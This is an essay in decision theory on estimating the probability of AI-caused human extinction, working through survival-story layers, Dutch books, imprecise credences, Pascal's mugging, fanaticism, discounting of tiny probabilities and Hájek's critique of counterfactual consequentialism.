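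An estimate is easier to discuss when its conditions are stated. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger thinks the risk from current models is low, but worries about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. If we ignore other routes to extinction, his figure is roughly the probability that such a system arrives within the decade, multiplied by the probability of extinction if it does. A 50% chance of arrival and a 20% chance of extinction give 10%, as do an 80% chance of arrival and a 12.5% chance of extinction. People with these two views should prioritize different work, even though their totals are the same.

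*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, takes this approach further. It describes four ways humanity might survive, and treats them as layers of protection that must all fail before AI destroys us. P(doom), the probability of that result, is the probability that the first layer fails, multiplied by the probability that each later layer fails given that all the earlier ones have. The last two columns below are made-up inputs that show how much these conditions matter.

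| Survival story | Main obstacle | Fails, if layers are independent | Fails, given earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science can't produce extremely powerful AI | Rapid progress, with much talent and money behind it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Humanity bans the research | The whole world must agree, though each party wants the benefits | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us | Conflict over resources and over our plans to control AI | 0.5 | 0.7 |
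| We detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| All four fail | | 0.06 | 0.17 |

The second set of inputs nearly triples the risk. It could be right if, for example, a world that had failed to agree on a ban was also racing too fast to be careful about alignment.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in the survival stories to rule out a significant risk. Whether they are right depends on what counts as significant. A 68% chance that each layer works when the earlier ones have failed is enough to bring P(doom) down to 1%, and that doesn't sound unreasonable. Bringing it down to one in a million takes about 97% for each layer, which sounds unreasonably confident.

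Their P(doom) also differs from the quantity Hubinger estimated, which was the probability of AI killing everyone within ten years. Theirs covers a few thousand years and includes near-extinction and a future in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. A P(doom) of 10% in their sense would be a much milder claim.

### Why credences should add up

This multiplication assumes that credences obey the probability axioms. Under these axioms, no credence is negative, a certainty has a credence of 1, and the credence that either of two mutually exclusive outcomes will happen is the sum of the credences in each. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in extinction must therefore have a credence of 0.9 in survival. The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is about betting. Rain is a better example here than extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die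 out.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.3 that it won't. She thinks 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 30 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and she will buy or sell at those prices. A bookmaker buys both tickets from her for 90 cents. One of them has to win, so she pays out $1 and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person is open to a Dutch book if and only if their credences break the axioms of probability. Defenders of the Dutch book argument conclude that breaking the axioms is irrational.

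In *Arguments for—or Against—Probabilism?* (2008), Hájek pointed out that the argument can be reversed. The same woman would also happily buy both tickets for 90 cents, and then she gains 10 cents whatever the weather. Everyone who breaks the axioms, and no one else, can find bets that they consider fair and that guarantee a profit. If the sure loss shows that breaking the axioms is irrational, the sure gain seems to show that it is a good idea.

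He repairs the argument by considering bets that a person thinks are fair or better than fair. People who obey the axioms can then also get a sure gain, for instance by paying 90 cents for a ticket that is certain to pay $1. So a guaranteed profit is no longer exclusive to people who break the axioms, but they are still the only ones exposed to a guaranteed loss.

The repair works, but it is little help in judging the risk from AI. A bookmaker can't guarantee a profit against someone whose credences are 0.1 in extinction and 0.9 in survival, or against someone whose credences are 0.001 and 0.999.

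### Ranges that reach zero

Hubinger said "greater than 10 percent" rather than giving an exact figure, and Hájek thinks most credences are similarly imprecise. His own credence in rain the next day was "0.6-ish", and one way to represent it is as a range from 0.5 to 0.7. He acknowledges the objection that someone who couldn't give one exact number now has to give two. A smooth curve over the possible values would need even more precision. One reply is that the range is only a model of a person's state of mind, so we shouldn't expect to find its endpoints there.

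A person can narrow the range for their credence in rain by comparing it with a 100-ticket lottery. If rain seems more likely than a win for someone who holds 50 tickets, and less likely than a win for someone who holds 70, their credence is between 0.5 and 0.7. The same test works for extinction, and unlike the bookmaker's tickets, it doesn't require anyone to survive to collect winnings.

In a 2000 paper, Hájek used imprecise credences to argue against Pascal's Wager. Suppose someone's credence in God covers a range from zero up to some number x. For every value above zero, wagering for God has the higher expected utility, as before. At zero, the infinite reward drops out, and the choice is between a believer's life and an unbeliever's life in a godless world. If the unbeliever's life is better, not believing has the higher expected utility there. The range as a whole then doesn't settle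 which choice is better, so rationality doesn't require belief.

Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, replied that such a range is dogmatic. Updating on evidence can't raise a probability of zero, so the bottom of the range would stay at zero even if a voice boomed from the sky and a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, appeared in the clouds. Someone with this range would also refuse to pay a penny for a ticket that pays $100 million if God exists. Duncan says Hájek had shown that people might have such credences, but not that it would be rational to have them.

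Duncan also thinks we can often choose sensibly when a range doesn't settle which option is better. Suppose one free lottery ticket has an expected value somewhere between $0 and $2,000, and another somewhere between $1,999 and $5,997. Hájek had suggested that an option is definitely better only if all its possible values are higher, so the $1 overlap means that neither ticket is definitely better. Duncan says we should obviously take the second. He proposes rules such as averaging each option's best and worst expected values, which favours wagering for God. However, the average is infinite for anything that might lead to belief, so the rule rates going for a beer just as highly, and Hájek's other objection to the Wager applies again.

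The charge of dogmatism is harder to answer, and a range that includes zero is in tension with Hájek's own view that a credence of zero in something possible is theoretically irrational. Hájek and Jackson mention that the range could instead start at an infinitely small number, but they note that infinitely small probabilities have their own problems.

With an infinite reward, any probability range with a lower end above zero would be enough to settle the matter. The stakes of an AI catastrophe can be finite, and then a lower end above zero may not be enough. Suppose a precaution uses up 1 unit of value and would prevent a catastrophe that would destroy 1,000. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,000. A range from 0 to 0.1 doesn't settle whether to take it, but neither does a range from 0.0005 to 0.1, because both include probabilities above and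 below 1 in 1,000.

Evidence can't raise a probability of zero. Suppose a warning sign appears that is nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if not. The top of the range rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and after several more such signs it is close to 1. The bottom stays at zero, so the precaution is never worth taking across the whole range, however strong the evidence gets. If the range had started at 0.0005, the first sign would have raised its lower end to about 0.0045, and the precaution would have been worth taking across the whole range. Someone who doubts Hubinger's figure can therefore choose a very low lower end, but if they choose zero, no warning could ever settle the question for them.

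## Do his arguments count against longtermism and work on AI risk?

Even a very unlikely catastrophe can be worth taking precautions against if it would destroy enough. Longtermists count everyone who might ever live, so the losses they worry about are enormous. Critics object that almost any story about the end of the world could then determine what we do.

Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, coined the name in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the case into a dialogue in 2009. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) retells Bostrom's version. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres to help orphans in the Seventh Dimension, and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if his credence in the promise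 is one in a quadrillion, paying gets him a thousand happy days in expectation. If his credence is lower, the stranger can promise more.

This last step assumes that Pascal's credence falls more slowly than the promise grows. If every doubling of the promise more than halved his credence, the mugger would never gain by promising more. But it is hard to see why Pascal's credence should fall that fast, since the main reason for doubt, that strangers don't have magic powers, applies to small promises too.

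The reward is finite, so the expected value of paying is well defined, unlike in the Pasadena game. Paying also doesn't tie with every other option, as wagering for God does in Pascal's Wager. Pascal can't use Hájek's coin-toss objection to the Wager here, because tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger halves the expected reward.

Hájek mentions the mugging only in passing. When Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that nobody would believe an offer of the St. Petersburg game, Hájek said, "Now we get into Pascal's mugging, I think", and went back to the infinite case. But he rejects the idea that utility has a ceiling, and anyone who rejects it while keeping expected utility theory has to pay some possible mugger.

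### Trading with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Thomas presents an argument for fanaticism that doesn't assume expected utility theory, and gives most of the credit for it to Nick Beckstead. In the argument, God gives you a machine that will certainly create 100 people with good lives. The devil offers to swap it for one that would create 1,000 people but has only a billionth of 1% chance of failing. That seems like a good trade. He then offers 10,000 people for another equally small drop in the chance of success, and keeps making similar offers. After about 23 trillion trades, you have a machine that would create an unimaginable number of people, but its chance of working is less than 1 in 10^100, and it fails when you press the button.

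If every trade was an improvement, it seems that the last machine must be better than the first. That view is fanaticism, which Thomas calls recklessness. If some trade wasn't an improvement, then at that point ten times as many people weren't worth losing a billionth of 1% of probability. Thomas calls this view timidity, and within expected utility theory it amounts to a ceiling on utility. A few philosophers would instead deny that a series of improvements has to add up to an improvement.

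Timidity can make a comparison between two options depend on people whom nobody here can affect. Suppose that two unlikely events are possible, and the first is a trillion times likelier than the second. Option A leads to n people if either event happens. Option B leads to a trillion times n people, plus another n, but only if the first event happens. B has a very slightly lower chance of leading to any people, but it could lead to vastly more, so a timid person must sometimes refuse to call it better. Now suppose that if the first event happens, n of those people will live in a distant galaxy whatever we choose. Apart from them, A creates n people only if the second event happens, while B creates a trillion times as many with a trillion times the probability. The timid person still can't call B better, because of the people in the distant galaxy.

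Fanatics have problems too. Someone who gives up a utopia for a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward should also give it up for the same chance of an infinite one, which brings back the Wager. Fanatics must also accept that some gambles, like the St. Petersburg game, are better than any of their possible prizes. If that game is played twice, with separate coin tosses, the first play is better than any prize the second could give, so it seems better than the second play. But by the same reasoning, the second seems better than the first. Hájek's dominance argument avoids this contradiction because it compares games that use the same coin tosses, but a fanatic still has to explain where the reasoning fails. Thomas leaves the choice between the two views open.

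### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the St. Petersburg game, thought we should treat very small probabilities as zero, but it is hard to say how small they must be. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because he thought reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton, who defended the Wager against Hájek's coin, sets his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of tossing 50 tails in a row.

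Ignoring every outcome whose probability falls below a threshold doesn't work, because we can divide any outcome into less probable ones. The chance of extinction by asteroid in any particular hour is small enough to ignore, so we would ignore the risk in every hour. Kosonen considers a better rule: rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small probability at each end. But she finds that people who discount small probabilities are open to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss.

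Kosonen argues that longtermism survives discounting small probabilities, even though discounting seems to be an easy way to reject both longtermism and the mugger. She first considers the argument that existential catastrophes are too unlikely to matter, and answers that even cautious estimates of their probability this century are above any sensible threshold. She then considers the argument that too few future people are left once we ignore remote possibilities such as settling space. To test this, she asks how many future people there would have to be for a $10,000 donation to reduce existential risk to do more good than spending the money on malaria nets, which would save about 2.5 lives.

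| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in extinction risk | Future lives needed to match the nets |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |

If 11 billion people at a time live on Earth for another 87,000 years, there will be about 12 trillion future lives. That is plenty for AI safety but too few for the other two. For AI safety, an expected future of 265 years for humanity is enough.

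The remaining argument is that one donor has almost no chance of making a difference. A chance of 1 in 10 billion is above Monton's threshold for ignoring small chances but far below Buffon's. Kosonen replies that rules for ignoring such chances either rank an option too low when it is at least as good as the alternative whatever happens, or produce circular preferences. That is a good reason to doubt the rules, but it doesn't change the donor's chance of making a difference.

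### Is work on AI safety a mugging?

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes Pascal's ale also makes vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal should buy the stranger a pint. Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion and, if the plague is real, gives the brewery story one in a million. The credence that both are true is therefore one in a quadrillion. But 10^16 people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation.

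Pascal objects that something else will almost certainly wipe out humanity first. Even if the chance of that is 99%, the pint is still worth a tenth of a life. (The mugger says 200 days, but by his own figure of 20,000 days in a life it should be 2,000.) Pascal pays, and the stranger warns him that the future of humanity will now mug him every waking moment. Even his route to the shops matters, because he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war.

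Someone could say the same of a person who works on AI safety. Here is an illustration with invented inputs. Suppose there is a 10% risk that AI kills everyone, about the level that Hubinger's estimate exceeds, and a one-in-a-million chance that one person's work would avert the catastrophe if it were coming. The expected number of lives saved is:

- Counting the 8 billion people alive now: 0.1 × 0.000001 × 8 billion = 800
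- Counting 10^16 future people: 0.1 × 0.000001 × 10^16 = 1 billion

The chance that one person makes the difference is small here, but the risk itself is large. Balfour's Pascal, by contrast, thinks the plague is almost certainly made up. The far future is used only to raise the estimate from 800 lives saved to a billion, and a career that saved 800 lives would already be very good.

The charge is stronger if the one-in-a-million figure is too generous. At one in a billion, the work saves an expected 0.8 present lives, or a million lives if we count future people. The case for doing it then rests almost entirely on the future people, as it does with the pint. Tarsney (2023) modelled how hard it is to affect the far future predictably and reached mixed conclusions. The case for longtermism looked robust for people who simply maximise expected value and accept relying on minuscule probabilities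 of astronomical payoffs, but the critics object to that reliance.

The figure of 10^16 can also be disputed. Kosonen discusses an argument by David Thorstad that a high risk makes the future less valuable, because if the danger continues, humanity probably won't last long. Suppose the risk stays at 10% in every century, with 11 billion people living for 80 years each. Averting this century's catastrophe then adds about 140 billion lives, and the billion in the illustration falls to about 14,000. The larger number depends on the assumption that the danger will mostly pass.

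On the other side, work on AI risk looks much less like a mugging when we consider everyone doing it. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. In the mugging, buying a million pints wouldn't make the stranger's plague any more likely to be real. If everyone working on AI risk followed a rule of ignoring their own small chance, nobody would be left working on the problem.

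The value of donations depends on the inputs in the same way. Kosonen's figure for AI safety assumes a 0.1% risk and a guess, from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, that a billion dollars would remove 1% of it. On those numbers, $10,000 saves 0.8 of a present life, which is less than malaria nets would save unless future lives are counted too. With a 10% risk and the same guess, it saves 80 present lives. AI safety matches malaria nets on present lives alone at a risk of about 0.3%. A sceptic about AI safety would therefore do better to challenge the estimate of what the money achieves than to object to tiny probabilities.

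Hájek's practical advice was to give crazy cases probability zero. That justifies dismissing the Seventh Dimension, and perhaps the brewery. It justifies dismissing AI risk only if there are separate grounds for thinking that the risk is a crazy case, and he doesn't give any in his arguments.

### A future without an expected value

The calculations so far assume that the future has an expected value. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the future of humanity may be a lot like a version of the Pasadena game that Hájek once described as "a highly idealised thought experiment about a physically impossible game".

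Suppose that people settle places so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach another. Each settlement may die out or found new ones, and Wilkinson assumes that founding a new one is at least as likely as dying out. The more settlements there are, the harder it is for all of them to fail. He also allows that life might on average be good or bad. He simplifies the result to what he calls the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is:

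p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|), where a and b are positive constants

In this game, the chance of exceeding a total falls only about tenfold when the total is 100 times larger, so larger and larger futures add more and more to the expected value. The good futures contribute plus infinity and the bad ones minus infinity, so the sum is undefined, even though every possible future has a finite value. As in Hájek's example of pizza and Chinese food, any credence above zero in this model makes the expected value of every choice undefined. If we add up value impartially across people and judge only by ordinary expected value, saving a child today is no better than doing nothing.

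Colyvan's method of comparing differences can rank saving the child higher, but it fails for actions that change the probability of extinction. To fix this, Wilkinson lines up the possible futures from worst to best, cuts off the same small probability, ε, at each end, and calculates the expected value from the rest. He then takes the limit of this result as ε shrinks towards zero. The Aquila game gets a value of zero, because its good and bad halves cancel. To compare two actions, he applies the same procedure to the difference between them at each point in the line. Preventing extinction then counts as an improvement if the future is more likely to be good than bad, and a harm if it is more likely to be bad.

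The repair can reverse a preference between two options when we mix each with the same third option, which most decision theorists consider irrational. It also relies on cutting equally from both ends, and Nover and Hájek denied that the Pasadena game has any special order for adding up its outcomes. Wilkinson answers that only equal cuts give every symmetrical gamble the value at its midpoint. This constraint is reasonable, though someone who finds these gambles baffling may not share the intuition behind it.

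The repair also makes longtermism more extreme. If the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability that humanity survives, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now. Kosonen's rule also ignores both ends of the line, but the portion it ignores has a fixed size. That would avoid giving survival infinite priority, but would leave the rule open to the money pumps. Wilkinson notes that giving extreme futures less weight, as a risk-sensitive theory can, would also solve the problem.

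### The evening at the pub

Hájek's own challenge to theories about the long run concerns counterfactuals, not tiny probabilities. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, criticises objective consequentialism, the view that one act is better than another if and only if its consequences are better, perhaps until the end of history. We perform only one of the two acts, so the view depends on what would have happened if we had performed the other.

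On Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's standard account, "if P had happened, Q would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where P happens, Q happens in those most similar to ours. Hájek thinks this gives absurdly specific answers. Lewis's version favours worlds that match our history for as long as possible, so it seems to imply that if Hájek had scratched his finger yesterday, he would have done it at exactly midnight.

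He proposes instead that the counterfactual is true only if the chance of Q given P was 1, at a time when P could still have turned out true or false. On this view, most counterfactuals are false. If you had let go of a cup, it would very probably have fallen, but someone might have slid a table under it. He argues that a high chance isn't enough for truth, because each ticket in a large lottery has a high chance of losing. If that made it true that each ticket would lose, it would follow that they all would. He softens this by saying that false counterfactuals can be close enough to the truth to use, just as we treat tennis balls as spheres when packing them in a box.

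In his main example, you help an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub. Hájek accepts that there is a fact about how good the rest of history is after you help her. If you had gone to the pub, your trip would have slightly changed other people's movements, and with them the timing of conceptions. Which child was conceived next would have depended on which sperm fertilised the egg, and that child would have had children too. One possible history contains new Gandhis and Einsteins, and another contains a new Hitler followed by a new Stalin. None of these histories has a chance of 1 conditional on your going to the pub, so Hájek concludes that there is no fact about which would have happened.

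Determinism doesn't rescue the view, because "going to the pub" could mean arriving 17 or 18 milliseconds after 6:03, and that difference could greatly change the century that follows. If we specify the millisecond, the act is no longer one you can choose, since nobody controls their arrival that precisely. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness, to go with cluelessness, our inability to know most of the consequences of what we do. He adds that determinism needs the state of the whole world to settle what happens next, and even a perfect description of your trip would leave out the rest of the world.

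Some philosophers believe there are facts about what would have happened if we had chosen differently. Hájek names John Hawthorne, Sarah Moss, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson, who calls them "counterfacts". The Molinists held an earlier, religious version of this view, in which God knows what would have happened in every case. Hájek takes these defenders seriously, and his argument won't persuade anyone who already accepts such facts. They still have to deal with clumsiness, because a fact about the 17-millisecond arrival is no use to someone who can't aim for it.

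Wiblin suggested evaluating the pub trip by averaging over the many ways it might go, weighted by their probabilities. Hájek called this "a big improvement", but pointed out that it abandons the original theory. Longtermists can accept the change easily, because Kosonen, for one, defines longtermism in terms of expected influence on the value of the world. An AI safety researcher needs only a reasonable estimate of how much their work lowers the probability of human extinction, even if it isn't true that humanity would have died out without that work.

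That estimate may be hard to get. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that effects we cannot foresee at all make no difference to expected value. This is a good answer to worries about the timing of conceptions. But she thinks cluelessness can still arise when we have specific reasons to suspect systematic effects. Safety research could be such a case, since it might prevent a disaster but might also help companies release dangerous systems sooner. Balfour's Pascal suggests that the risks of driving to either shop cancel out, and the mugger replies that they are unlikely to be exactly equal.

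Switching to expected consequences also brings back the problems of expected value. If someone gives Wilkinson's model even a little credence, neither helping the old lady nor going to the pub has an ordinary expected value for them, so they can't compare the two that way.
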